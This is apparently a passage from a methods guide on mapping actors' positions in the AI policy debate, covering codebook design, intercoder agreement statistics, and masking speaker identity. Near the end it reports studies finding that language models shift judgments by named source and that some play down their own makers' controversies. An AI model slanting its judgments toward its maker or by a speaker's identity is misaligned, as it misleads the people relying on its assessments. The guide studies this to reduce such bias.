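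When an actor's position changes, the analyst should add a new row to the data and keep the old one. Each row needs the date, the version of the text, the answer and, if the answer is conditional, the condition. The CalChamber (2024) status report on that year's bills records most of these details in one line. For a bill on pesticides near schools, it notes that the chamber moved from opposed to neutral after amendments of 26 June narrowed the bill. The analyst should say that an actor changed its mind only if the actor gave different answers about the same text, or about a question that does not depend on any text, such as whether governments should halt frontier training. If the text changed between the answers, the data show only that the actor responded to a new proposal.

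California's committees also disagree about how long a position lasts. The privacy committee assumes that an old position stands until the sender updates it, while the human services committee requires a new letter after a substantial amendment. A codebook for a fast-moving bill should follow the stricter rule and have coders leave an actor's position blank after such an amendment until the actor speaks again. Some actors do so quickly. In a letter of 19 August 2024, House Science Committee Democrats acknowledged the changes to SB 1047 and wrote that "substantial problems" remained, so a coder can record their objections to the amended bill without assuming that an earlier position still holds.

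### Fixed in advance or drawn from the texts

An analyst can write the questions before reading the texts or develop them while reading. Questions fixed in advance let the analyst compare debates. If coders use the same six questions for the Californian debate of 2024 and the federal debate of 2026, any difference in the answers can't be due to changed questions.

Coders can't use the six questions to record a disagreement nobody thought to ask about. For example, the questions don't cover Anthropic's requests, also in its July letter, that legislators delete identity checks on large buyers of cloud computing and a section on uniform pricing, and narrow the protection for whistleblowers.

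Hall, Basseches and colleagues (2024), in *CHORUS*, object to fixed categories on broader grounds. They argue that researchers sort interest groups by industry, and bills by issue, based on intuitions about what each type of group ought to want. They compiled more than 13 million recorded positions on bills in 17 US states and grouped organisations by which bills they supported and opposed. The resulting coalitions often matched industries, but industry labels would have hidden important exceptions. This approach needs many recorded positions per actor, which few participants in the AI debate have. It also misses measures that legislators never introduced as bills.

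Questions drawn from the texts fit the debate better but depend more on the analyst's taste. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018) notes that researchers usually read some of the documents before writing a codebook, and that no single codebook is correct for a set of texts. It warns that an analyst who uses the same documents to invent categories and to test a finding may mistake noise for a result. The paper is about experiments, but a map of positions can go wrong in the same way. Suppose an analyst reads Anthropic's letters first, notices the company's preference for deterring harm over prescribing safety measures, and writes a category for that view in much the same words as Anthropic. Few other actors use those words, so Anthropic appears to be the only one that holds the view.

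### Develop, freeze, code

Egami and colleagues' remedy is to split the documents at random, develop the codebook on one part and apply the finished version to the other. For positions on AI, a workable procedure combines this split with a fixed core of questions:

1. Start with questions about named measures, such as the six above, and keep their wording so that other studies can reuse it.
2. Put a random part of the corpus aside for development, perhaps a fifth, with texts from every type of source and period.
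3. Read the development texts and add questions by a stated rule, for example whenever five unconnected actors take a view on a measure that the core doesn't cover.
4. Have coders try the draft on fresh batches of development texts, and revise it.
5. Freeze the codebook, with a date and a version number, and code the rest.

It is hard to know when to stop revising a codebook. Tai and Li suggest reading five to ten of the documents behind each recurring error to find its cause. The coder may have misapplied a clear rule, the answer key may be wrong, the wording may be unclear, or the codebook may lack a rule that requires a new decision about the concept. They reworded an entry only if the same fault in its wording explained most of the cases. They did not change the entry for government attacks on civilians in the Pakistani data, because near-identical reports of soldiers destroying suspected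 militants' houses had different labels in the answer key. They also logged the old wording, the new wording and the reason for each change, which lets readers check whether the revisions kept favouring one side.

After the freeze, coders should flag passages that raise a policy question outside the codebook, and the analyst should report how many there were. A handful is normal. If many actors disagree about a question that isn't in the codebook, the analyst needs to write a new version and recode everything, since actors would otherwise be coded on different questions. In a small corpus, the analyst can also code the development texts with the frozen version and include them in the map, but should then produce a second map without them. If a camp appears only in the map that includes these texts, the codebook may fit them too closely.

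### Reviewers from opposed sides

Coders can answer a question consistently even when its wording is unfair. Tai and Li warn that their improved scores show only that a model could reproduce the existing labels more easily, and that experts still have to judge what a category should mean. On a contested subject, those experts usually have a side. On liability, for example, a supporter would write "Should developers be accountable for the harm they cause?", while an opponent would write "Should developers face lawsuits over crimes committed by their users?"

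The analyst should therefore show the draft to at least one person from each side of every question before the freeze. For liability, that could be someone who has campaigned for it and someone who has lobbied against it. It helps to ask each reviewer to identify any word their side would not accept and any view their side holds that none of the five answers fits, and to code a few passages with the names removed. If both reviewers code a passage alike, the wording probably leaves little room for their politics to affect the coding. If each codes it in a way that favors their own side, the entry needs a clearer rule or another near miss.

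Reviewers may also try to make their own side look moderate, so they should comment before anyone has seen results and should not have a veto. Where they can't agree on a term, the wording of a bill is often the best substitute. If no such wording exists, coders can code a sample of texts under each side's version. The analyst then reports how many answers change and for which actors.

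## Measuring agreement between coders

After freezing the codebook, the analyst can test it by having two people code the same texts separately. If their answers often differ, the map depends on who did the coding.

### From training to the test sample

Before the freeze, coders practise on the development texts, review their mistakes with the analyst, and then code a pilot batch independently. Their disagreements show what still needs revising. In *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), two coders agreed on 23 of 30 items for one category, and on 27 of 30 after changes to the codebook. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, rose from 0.255 to 0.609. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* reports a similar gain for three coders, whose alpha on one question rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 after the codebook was given clearer definitions and rules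 for mixed cases. However, these coders were reading the same 100 texts for the second time, so familiarity may explain some of the improvement.

The real test therefore needs a random sample of texts that nobody used for training or revision. The Comparative Manifesto Project, whose coders divide election manifestos into short units and assign each to one of 56 categories, did not keep training and test texts separate. Volkens (2002) explains in *Manifesto coding instructions* that coders train on the reliability test in the project's handbook. Benoit (2011) reports in the lecture slides *Day 3* that the reliability figure published with the data is a correlation between the share of text a coder put in each category and the shares in a master version. This correlation can be high even when the coding is poor. If two coders each mark half the statements as support, but opposite halves, their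 shares match perfectly even though they disagree about every statement.

Coders must also work alone and only from the written codebook. Krippendorff warns in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti* that agreement will be deceptively high if the coders are close acquaintances, have a stake in the result, received undocumented training, or settled doubtful cases by consensus. Two colleagues at an advocacy group who wrote the codebook together could meet all these conditions. At least one coder should have had no part in writing it, because outsiders can agree far less than the original team, as they did on Tai and Li's summit codebook.

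Measuring agreement requires at least two coders, and Krippendorff thinks two may be too few. Van Enschot, Spooren and colleagues (2024), in *Taming our wild data*, suggest three or more when the categories are hard to apply. They also describe an option that takes less work, in which two coders both code the same third of the material and divide the rest between them once their agreement is high enough.

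### Where a statement begins and ends

Coders first divide a text into the passages that will receive codes, a step called unitising, and they can disagree about where those passages begin and end. One coder may treat a paragraph on liability as a single statement, while another finds a second statement in it about safety plans. According to Benoit's slides, when trained coders divided the same manifesto text, the number of units they found had a standard deviation of 19. If the totals were roughly normally distributed, two coders picked at random would typically differ by about 20 units.

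Teams often settle these differences before they measure agreement. In *ChatGPT for President! Presupposed content in politicians versus GPT-generated texts* (2025), two coders compared the passages they had marked, discussed those that only one had found, and discarded any they could not agree on. They then calculated agreement on the remaining passages. Their result measures how consistently they classified those passages, but a newcomer might not have found the same ones.

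Krippendorff calculates separate coefficients. One compares which stretches of text the coders marked as relevant, weighted by length, and another compares the codes they gave to the stretches they both marked. In a study of positions, the analyst can often avoid the problem by making the document the unit. For each document and each question in the codebook, the coder chooses an answer or leaves a blank. The analyst first measures agreement on whether there is an answer or a blank, which shows whether coders can tell that an actor has raised a question. The analyst then measures agreement on the answers, using only the documents where both coders gave one.

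### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Percent agreement is the share of units that two coders gave the same code. It is easy to understand, but coders who guess will agree some of the time, and more often if there are few categories or one category is very common.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

kappa = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

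To get *p*ₑ, the analyst multiplies the two coders' rates of using each category and adds up the products. As Van Enschot and colleagues point out, this makes *p*ₑ lower for coders who use the categories at different rates, so the same level of agreement gives them a higher kappa. Suppose two coders agree on 60 of 100 statements. If both code 40 statements as support, kappa is 0.17. If one codes 80 as support and the other 40, kappa rises to 0.29, even though they disagree about how common support is.

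Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ.

Here *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if the same codes were assigned to the statements at random. Alpha calculates *D*ₑ from the pooled codes of all coders, so it doesn't matter how often each coder used each category, and alpha is 0.17 in both cases above. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, shows that alpha also works with more than two coders, missing codes and ordered categories. These are good reasons to prefer it for coding positions.

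When categories are ordered, such as oppose, mixed and support, confusing support with opposition should count as a larger disagreement than confusing support with mixed. The ordinal form of alpha therefore weights each disagreement by the squared distance between the two answers. That distance is half the number of codes in the two answers' categories, plus all the codes in any categories between them.

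Suppose two coders rate 100 statements and together use oppose 80 times, mixed 40 times and support 80 times. The distance from oppose to mixed is 80 + 40 − 60 = 60, and from oppose to support it is 80 + 40 + 80 − 80 = 120. Ordinal alpha squares these distances, so a full reversal counts four times as much as a one-step difference. With ten disagreements, ordinary alpha is 0.84 whichever categories the coders confused. Ordinal alpha is 0.94 if all ten are one step apart and 0.75 if all ten are reversals.

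The ordinal form suits only answers that have an order. The five answers in the codebook above need the ordinary form because "no position" is not a midpoint between support and opposition, and "conditional" may lie anywhere between them.

### The same 92%, two very different results

Suppose two coders each code the same 100 statements as "support" or "oppose". They disagree on eight. The first coder codes four of these as "oppose", and the second coder codes the other four as "oppose".

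| | Lopsided sample | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| Both say support | 90 | 46 |
| Both say oppose | 2 | 46 |
| They disagree | 8 | 8 |
| Percent agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Disagreements expected by chance | 11.3 | 50.3 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.29 | 0.84 |

For two coders and two categories, Krippendorff calculates alpha by multiplying the number of disagreements by one less than the total number of codes, dividing by the product of the two category totals, and subtracting the result from 1. The lopsided sample has 188 codes for support and 12 for oppose, so alpha is 1 − (199 × 8)/(188 × 12) = 0.29. In the balanced sample, with 100 of each, it is 1 − (199 × 8)/(100 × 100) = 0.84.

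Whether eight disagreements in 100 statements is a good result depends on how many chance would produce. When 94% of the codes are "support", two people drawing codes blindly from the pool would disagree on about 11 statements in 100, so the actual coders did little better than chance. In the balanced sample, blind drawing would give about 50 disagreements, so eight is a great improvement.

Real studies show the same contrast. Among the 14 tasks in *Observational Equivalence*, coders looking for commercial issues agreed 90% of the time, with an alpha of 0.37. On fiscal policy, they agreed 88% of the time, but alpha was 0.73. In *Same question, different history* (2026), two AI annotators agreed on 97% of responses, but kappa was only 0.60 because the category of interest made up about 5% of the data.

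Texts about AI risk are probably often lopsided. An open letter includes only people willing to sign it, and a group that campaigns for licensing will ask for it in nearly every submission. Few actors will say in public that they oppose safety testing, even if they fight every bill that requires it. Most documents also don't address most of the questions in a codebook. If the analyst counts a blank as an answer, two coders can agree 95% of the time mainly because they left the same questions blank, such as a question about open weights when the text is a letter on copyright.

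A low kappa on lopsided data matters for a map of positions because the map depends on finding the opponents. Some researchers regard such scores as a quirk of the formula, and *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) calls high agreement with a low kappa "a prevalence artifact, not necessarily poor coding". The coders in the example made no more mistakes in the lopsided sample than in the other, but each found six opposing statements there and they agreed on only two. Either coder working alone would therefore have reported four opposing statements that the other would have rejected.

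*Methodological Harness* avoids low kappas on lopsided categories by requiring 90% raw agreement instead whenever one answer makes up at least 85% of the data. The lopsided sample would pass that test, so the rule works poorly for coding positions. Calculating agreement separately for each answer, as Van Enschot and colleagues recommend, is more informative. For each answer, the analyst doubles the number of statements on which both coders chose it and divides by the total number of times the two coders used it. This gives 0.96 for support and 0.33 for oppose in the lopsided sample, and 0.92 for both in the balanced sample.

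If opposition is rare, a random sample must be large to test whether coders agree on it. If 6% of statements express opposition, the coders would need about 500 statements to find 30 opposing ones. The analyst can instead add texts that are likely to contain opposition and report alpha for them separately, since it doesn't describe the whole corpus.

### How high alpha should be

Krippendorff's customary thresholds are 0.80 for data an analyst can rely on and 0.667 for data that support only tentative conclusions. Researchers still use them for AI coders, as in *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Deductive Qualitative Coding* (2025). Unreliable data make a valid conclusion less likely, so agreement should be well above chance before the analyst draws one. At 0.80, coders disagree one fifth as much as chance would predict, and at 0.667 one third as much. These cutoffs are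 conventions that don't follow from the formula, and the analyst should require higher agreement when a mistake would do serious harm, for instance when the map will publicly name companies as opponents of a safety law.

Van Enschot and colleagues object that fixed cut-offs ignore a study's purpose, and would accept lower agreement in exploratory work than in hypothesis tests. *Do not force agreement* (2016), a reply to Krippendorff, argues that reliability is about whether coders can give consistent results, and that culture and language make some tasks much harder than others even for well-trained coders. *Observational Equivalence* used 14 tasks from published political science, and only three reached 0.667. Its coders had no training or pilot round, so a prepared team would probably have done better, but the thresholds are clearly demanding for political texts.

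More seriously, a threshold gives researchers a reason to ask easier questions. Benoit's example of a perfectly reliable procedure is to code every sentence in every manifesto as "Economic growth: positive". In the AI debate, coders could agree almost perfectly on whether a text contains the word "licence" but learn very little about which actors support licensing. Thresholds are still useful as a warning. An analyst who publishes a map with an alpha of 0.5 should explain why readers should believe it. Even with an alpha of 0.85, the analyst still has to show that the questions were worth asking.

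Alpha is also an estimate from a sample, so it needs a confidence interval. To get one by bootstrapping, the analyst randomly draws 100 statements, with replacement, from the 100 coded ones and recalculates alpha. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The interval for the lopsided sample runs from about −0.05 to 0.65, so the data are compatible with pure guessing. The interval for the balanced sample runs from about 0.72 to 0.94, so that team has not shown that its true alpha is above 0.80, even though its estimate is 0.84.

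Statements from the same document tend to resemble each other, and treating them as unrelated makes the confidence interval too narrow. Li and Fang (2026) therefore resampled whole manifestos when they tested AI models on manifesto coding in *Right Domain, Wrong Code*. An analyst of the AI debate should resample whole documents, or whole actors if each actor wrote several.

### One figure for each question and type of actor

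An average alpha can hide poor agreement on a single question. If five questions have an alpha of 0.90 and the sixth has 0.30, the mean is 0.80 and the study appears reliable. The sixth may well be the question that divides the camps, because actors choose their words most carefully where they disagree most. *TACT* (2026), a procedure for coding with several AI models, reports the median, minimum and maximum across codes. With only six questions, the analyst can report all six alphas, each with its interval and the number of times coders used each answer.

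The analyst should also break the results down by type of actor. Campaign groups often state their demands bluntly, while companies tend to hedge, so coders may agree about the campaign groups but disagree about the companies. A single alpha for all actors would hide this difference. However, if the coders mark every statement by a campaign group as support for licensing, there is no variation, so *D*ₑ is zero and alpha is undefined. The coders may have made no mistakes, but the sample can't show whether they would have recognised opposition from such a group. In that case, the analyst should report the raw counts rather than a coefficient.

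### What happened when coders redid the party manifestos

The Comparative Manifesto Project's data are among the most widely used in political science, but nearly all of the manifestos had only one coder. In *Coder Reliability and Misclassification in the Human Coding of Party Manifestos*, Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2011) tested how closely another coder would have matched the result. They had coders trained by the project recode two manifesto excerpts online, one British and one from New Zealand. The excerpts were already divided into units, so the coders only had to choose the categories. Mikhaylov and colleagues then compared each coder's answers with the project's master version. Li and Fang later recalculated the percentages from the published data.

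| | British excerpt | New Zealand excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Coders | 17 | 12 |
| Units of text | 107 | 72 |
| Mean agreement with the master version | 47% | 60% |
| Median kappa against the master version | 0.43 | 0.54 |

On the British excerpt, a trained coder chose the master's category less than half the time. Mikhaylov and colleagues called misclassification "a serious and systemic problem" and recommended a much simpler set of categories. The errors also affected party positions. The project's left-right scale subtracts the share of left-wing statements from the share of right-wing ones. For one test document in Benoit's slides, the score is 25.2 in the master version but 5.96 for the median coder, a difference large enough to make a clearly right-wing party look nearly centrist.

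Li and Fang found further evidence while building their own dataset from the project's codes. In 590 cases, exactly the same sentence appeared more than once in a manifesto, and in 161 of these it was coded differently. Context can justify some of these differences, but probably no more than a quarter.

McDonald and Budge defend the project's estimates in *Getting it (approximately) right (and center and left!)*. They argue that the estimates have proved robust in a wide range of research, and that one of the two existing assessments of their error strongly overstates reliability while the other understates it. Errors in coding single sentences can also cancel out over a long document, but only if they go in both directions, and in the document above the median coder was far from the master version. The master version is itself one reading of the text, so some of that gap may come from the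 master version rather than the coders.

A codebook with six questions gives coders far fewer categories to confuse than one with 56 categories. But maps of the AI debate usually rely on far less text per actor than a manifesto contains, so errors are less likely to cancel out. If coders confuse support with opposition at random, the actors' averages move towards the middle and the camps look closer together than they are. If they make this mistake mainly with one type of actor, the measured positions of that whole group shift in one direction.

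### How coders can be wrong together

Two coders can get a perfect alpha while making the same mistake, such as assuming that anyone who fears human extinction wants strict laws. Suppose 100 statements concern a bill to license large AI models, with 50 for and 50 against, and 20 of those against come from people who fear extinction. If both coders share the assumption, they code those 20 statements as support and the other 80 correctly. Their alpha is 1.00, even though 20% of their codes are wrong and 40% of the opposing statements are recorded as support.

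If a third coder who doesn't share the assumption codes all 100 statements correctly, alpha for the three falls to 0.71. A team that cares only about the coefficient would conclude that the newcomer needs more training, and after that training all three would agree on the wrong answer. Van Enschot and colleagues raise a milder version of this worry when they ask whether heavily trained coders have merely learned a "trick".

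People who work on AI risk often read the same newsletters and hear the same rumours about who secretly opposes what, which can lead them to make the same coding errors. A team should therefore include coders who disagree about AI risk, record their views before coding starts, and check whether their coding disagreements follow those views. If the coder who favours strict laws keeps coding company letters as support and the sceptic keeps coding them as delay, the codebook needs a clearer rule for such letters. Hiding the speaker's name removes another common source of shared error.

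The analyst can also compare a sample of the codes with a source the coders have not seen, such as the actors' own answers to the same questions. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) used an outside check on two AI coders from different model families. On one measure, the two coders had an alpha of 0.76 with each other, but the measure scored only 0.417 in a first blind check of 48 units against human codes. It passed a later check of 24 units with 0.772. Both checks were small, but without them the researchers would have had only the AI coders' agreement as evidence.

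### What to do with a disagreement

The analyst should calculate agreement from the original codes and keep those codes in the data, even if the team later revises them. If the coders settled their disagreements first, the agreement figure would measure how well they negotiate.

When two coders disagree, a third person can adjudicate by reading the passage and both codes, without knowing who gave which, and deciding between them. This works best when one coder has overlooked a rule or a sentence. The adjudicator should write down the reason for each decision, because several similar reasons point to a gap in the codebook. If the adjudicator nearly always sides with the same coder, the final data are close to one person's reading, and the researchers should report this.

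Merging categories can raise agreement, because coders agree more easily on broad distinctions. Van Enschot and colleagues describe a study of how sentences connect, in which agreement was above 90% for four general types, 60–72% for their subtypes and 39–53% for the finest division. But merging also loses information. If coders can't separate "conditional" from "mixed", combining them would raise alpha, but Anthropic's July and August letters on SB 1047 would then get the same code. The analyst should merge only categories whose difference doesn't matter to the research question.

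If alpha stays low after several revisions, the actors may not have stated their positions in the texts, and researchers can drop the question. The study should still list the question and its score. A map without the question may make the debate look more united than it was, particularly if the actors were vague because the subject was divisive.

Some passages are ambiguous however good the codebook is, and forcing a single answer on them creates false precision, so it is better to report the range of readings. *Observational Equivalence* found that texts which divided its human coders also divided AI models, which suggests that the difficulty often lies in the text or the rules. It proposes calculating results twice, counting all the ambiguous texts one way and then the other. If a company has made 60 clear statements of support, 25 of opposition and 15 that a careful reader could take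 either way, between 60% and 75% of its statements are supportive. The range will be too narrow if the analyst misses some of the ambiguous texts.

Van Enschot and colleagues mention another way to preserve the variation between coders, and it suits maps well. A researcher studying intensified language reported each coder's results separately and drew firm conclusions only where all the results went in the same direction. An analyst of the AI debate can likewise draw a separate map from each coder's codes. A camp that appears on only one map is a product of that coder's reading.

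### The case against coefficients

Many qualitative researchers reject these measures. According to *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity*, the researcher's interpretation is the tool of analysis in reflexive thematic analysis, so agreement between coders is the wrong standard. Researchers show their rigour by examining their own influence on the work, recording their decisions and studying the material in depth. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) makes a narrower objection. Its two coders worked by consensus and reported no kappa because, they argued, it would measure how ambiguous a definition still was at that moment, not the quality of the final definition.

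While a codebook is still developing, talking through a hard passage can teach a team more than a coefficient, and someone who wants to understand how one manifesto imagines the future has nothing to count. But consensus doesn't show that people outside the team would have reached the same result, which is why Krippendorff warns against treating it as evidence of reliability. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* tests this by calculating kappa between the researchers' codes and a machine's, to see whether the finished codebook would work for an annotator who hadn't helped write it.

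Other people should be able to reproduce a map that assigns forty organisations to camps, and the organisations on it have a particular interest in trying. Even if the map's author develops the categories through discussion, two new coders can still apply the final version to a fresh sample. An interpretive essay on the same organisations doesn't need an alpha, but it also shouldn't report figures, such as that 70% of them oppose licensing.

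## Hiding who is speaking from the coder

An actor cue is information about the speaker that can sway a coder's reading of a text. The speaker's name alone can determine whether a coder chooses *support* or *oppose* for a phrase as vague as "sensible safeguards".

A cue to the speaker's identity raises coders' alpha along with their errors when they share an expectation about the speaker, but it can lower alpha when their expectations differ. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, asked four AI models how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on social and political topics. With no source given, the models' average agreement with one another was above 90% throughout, but naming a source reduced it. DeepSeek's model rated its agreement with a statement favouring Taiwan's independence at 85% when told that "a person" had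 written it and 0% when told that "a person from China" had, on the grounds that a Chinese author should accept the One-China principle. Rating agreement is different from coding, but a coder can also let the author's identity override the words. Because a cue can raise or lower alpha, only an experiment that varies the name can reveal its effect.

### Two experiments with random party labels

Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, gave ten coders 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos. They removed the party names and randomly attributed each statement to the Greens, the centre-left SPÖ, the centre-right ÖVP, the radical-right FPÖ or nobody. One coder might read "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" as "We Greens stand for…", while another might read it with the FPÖ's name in it. Coders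 marked each statement as positive or negative towards immigration, or as neutral or unclear.

*LLMs as annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2025) reprints the estimates. The Greens' name multiplied the odds of a more favourable code by about 2.6, and the FPÖ's name roughly halved them. The names of the two centrist parties had no detectable effect.

Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer suggest that coders rely on the party label when a statement is ambiguous. One of their statements, translated from German, is "We take a clear line on immigration and asylum policy", which doesn't specify the line. However, the models in their online appendix don't show that labels have a larger effect on ambiguous statements, since no interaction between party and ambiguity is statistically significant. An ambiguous statement is probably so close to the boundary between two codes that a label's usual effect is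 enough to change its code.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers gave the same statements and instructions to four language models, two from OpenAI and two from Meta. Each model coded every statement ten times under each of the five conditions. On average, the Greens' name made a positive code 13.9 percentage points more likely, and the FPÖ's name made a negative code 17.2 points more likely. Unlike the human coders, the models also reacted to the centrist parties. Telling them to ignore the party didn't remove the effect. Yet agreement between a model's ten runs was mostly close to or above an alpha of 0.8, and it didn't differ significantly between party labels.

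The models showed no party-specific bias in a second test, which used 200 statements on less divisive subjects where few people would know what each party thinks. In the AI debate, the speaker's name should therefore bias coding most on questions such as licensing, where coders think they know what a company wants.

The four models are old, but names also affect newer ones' answers. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu's *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (2026) tested sixteen models on sentences whose wording determined the correct label. Changing only the name of the politician, country or company still shifted the answers. For example, the models penalised defence and pharmaceutical firms.

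### A masking procedure

Masking means removing the cues before anyone codes the text. The work should go to someone who won't do any coding.

1. Extract passages by a written rule, such as every paragraph that contains one of a list of terms for licensing, plus the paragraphs on either side. The person doing this can see the names, so they shouldn't choose passages by judgement.
2. Replace the actor's name, staff, products and signature with one placeholder for everyone, such as [ACTOR]. A label like [COMPANY 1] would reveal the type of actor and let coders link its passages.
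3. Replace house phrases. "Our Responsible Scaling Policy" points to Anthropic, while "our safety policy" could come from any developer. Leave bill numbers and hedges alone, because the code may depend on them.
4. Shuffle the passages across actors and code one question at a time, so that coders finish all the passages on liability before they see any on licensing. After six passages in a row from one actor, a coder will have an opinion of it and read the seventh accordingly.
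5. Give each passage a random number and keep a key that links the number to the actor, date and source. The coders shouldn't see the key until their codes are final.

Removing the name alone may not be enough. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023) notes that related terms can be just as revealing, and would replace every term connected with the company in a headline about Apple. William Mullins of UC San Diego describes a more thorough method, in which a language model masks and paraphrases financial news until a second model can't identify the company. Among the articles that passed, the sentiment of the original and altered text agreed more than 90% of the time. But sentiment is a cruder measure than a policy position. Paraphrasing "does not support the bill in its current form" as "opposes the bill" changes the code, so masking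 without paraphrasing is safer.

Masking the speaker may help only modestly. Van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025), in *Whose truth is it anyway?*, showed 2,000 people in the Netherlands and 2,000 in the United States sentences that either named a party or replaced its name with "X". Some sentences made a demand, and others only raised a subject, such as "many immigrants are crossing our borders". In their main tests, they found little sign that masking reduced the influence of readers' ideology or political knowledge. In an exploratory analysis, 85% of readers saw a position in the vaguer sentences when the party was named, and 80% did when it was masked.

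### When the text gives its author away

Coders can also guess the author from the content. Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) removed names from 1,075 posts by three Spanish party leaders for *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* and wrote, "Anonymisation hides names but not positions." Of the three, only the prime minister could have written a post on behalf of the government. In AI policy, only a developer could write "we test our models before release". The subject can also be a cue. *Media Bias Detector* (2025) found that a language model associated climate change with Democrats and immigration with Republicans, whatever an article argued. A coder might similarly associate any mention of extinction with support for strict laws.

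The analyst should ask coders who they think wrote each passage and how sure they are, but only after they finish each batch, so that the question doesn't prompt them to guess while coding. If four types of actor are equally represented, random guesses about the type would be right a quarter of the time. A much higher rate means that coders can still tell who is speaking.

The analyst then compares the codes for guessed and unguessed texts. If coders mark 70% of recognised company passages as opposition but only 45% of unrecognised ones, their expectations may have influenced the coding. But blunt passages may also be easier to recognise, so the analyst should preferably compare coders who read the same passage and guessed differently. Wrong guesses are especially useful. If coders who attributed a company's passage to a safety group coded it as support, while the others coded it as opposition,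 their beliefs about the author probably caused the difference.

Asking the coder to name the actor is a weaker check when the coder is a language model, because a model that can't name an actor may still have recognised what kind of actor it is. *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models have difficulty naming the author of a quotation, and that their accuracy varies systematically between groups of authors.

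### Swapping the labels

A label-swap test measures the effect of the cue directly, by giving coders the same text under different authors' names. It needs only a subsample. Suppose an analyst takes 60 masked passages on licensing, of which independent readers have judged 40 clear and 20 ambiguous. Each passage exists in three versions: with no author, as the work of an AI company, and as the work of a safety group. Six coders read all 60 passages, each in only one version, so that two coders see each version. These are the invented results:

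| Share coded *support* | No author | "AI company" | "Safety group" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 clear passages | 40 of 80 (50%) | 39 of 80 (49%) | 41 of 80 (51%) |
| 20 ambiguous passages | 14 of 40 (35%) | 6 of 40 (15%) | 26 of 40 (65%) |

The label hardly matters for the clear passages. For the ambiguous ones, the share coded as support is 50 points higher under the safety group's name than under the company's, although the words are identical. Compared with the column without an author, the company's name lowers support by 20 points and the safety group's raises it by 30. A map made from unmasked texts would therefore exaggerate the distance between companies and safety groups. The analyst should tighten the rule for the ambiguous passages or report them as ambiguous. With only twenty passages, the gap needs a confidence interval, which the analyst can get by resampling whole passages.

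The false author must be believable. Yeste and colleagues attributed every post to each of the three leaders in turn and asked a language model to judge it while playing various citizens. A keyword check flagged 46% of the posts as implausible under at least one name, and support fell most under the implausible names. The model may have been reacting partly to the mismatch rather than to the leader. Dropping passages that don't fit every label avoids this problem, but the remaining passages will probably be vaguer than the corpus as a whole, so the test may overstate the bias in the full study.

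Coders must also know something about the names. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2025), a model reclassified a neutral video title as conservative when it was told that the video came from the conservative channel Newsmax, but its answers changed little for influencers and pundits it probably didn't recognise. Yeste and colleagues checked beforehand that their model recognised the three leaders and didn't claim to recognise invented names. The analyst should explain the deception to human coders afterwards, and should never include any codes made under false names in the map.

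If a language model does the coding, the analyst should include the model's maker among the labels. *Value Leakage* (2026) gave models a post that tagged an AI company and asked them to estimate the probability that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035. Claude Opus 4.7's estimate was about 3.2% higher when the post tagged Anthropic, GPT-5.5's didn't change for OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was about 3.9% lower for Google. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found that some models play down their own makers' controversies. Neither study tested how models code positions, but a company's model shouldn't be the only coder of that company's unmasked texts.

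### What coders lose without the name

Masking can also remove information that coders need. "By all means, let's ask Washington for permission to multiply matrices" is a joke if an accelerationist wrote it, but a coder who can't see the author may take it literally and record support for licensing. When an industry lobby asks for "harmonised" rules, it may be using a polite word for overriding state laws. Actors also define technical terms differently. One company calls a model "open" if anyone can download its weights, while another group uses the word only for models whose training data are also public.

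*Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) makes the same objection to masking in finance, with the example of a firm that announces 10,000 layoffs. A reader who doesn't know which firm it is can't tell whether that is a small cut or most of the workforce. Vallejo Vera and Driggers accept that a party cue can improve the coding if the coder's prior belief is correct.

A study of positions is supposed to test beliefs about what actors mean. A coder who reads "harmonised" as an attack on state laws because lobbies usually mean that will misread a lobby that means something else, and will also miss changes in an actor's position. The analyst can often give coders the context they need without naming the actor, by leaving more of the surrounding text in place or adding a note such as "elsewhere this actor uses 'open' to mean downloadable weights".

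Names should stay visible if the study is about how audiences understand a text, because audiences see the names too. Van der Velden and colleagues make this distinction between research on a text's author and research on its readers.

### Coding twice

The best compromise is to code the texts twice, first masked and then with the names restored, and to report how the results differ. The same coders can do both rounds, but only in that order, since they can't forget the names once they have seen them. The analyst should decide beforehand which round supplies the main map.

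In the second round, a coder who changes a code should write down why. "The next paragraph of the letter shows that this is sarcasm" is a good reason because anyone can check it. A change made because "they always oppose this" should stay out of the main map.

Coders are inconsistent, so some codes would change even if the names stayed hidden. The analyst can measure this by having coders repeat part of the masked round. Suppose 5% of codes change in the repeat, in both directions, and 12% change once the names are back, nearly all of them from *mixed* to *oppose* on company texts. Inconsistency can't account for a larger change that goes mostly one way. A study should report these changes by question and type of actor, and show both the masked and unmasked maps. If a camp of companies opposed to licensing appears only on the unmasked map, it depends on what coders knew or believed about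 the companies, and readers can judge which from the coders' written reasons.

### Coders from opposed sides

Masking never hides the speaker completely, so the team still needs coders who disagree about AI policy. *Uncovering Biases with Reflective Large Language Models* (2024) provides a precedent for recruiting them. It used news articles labelled by people who had declared their party affiliation, and compared the Democrats' ratings with the Republicans'.

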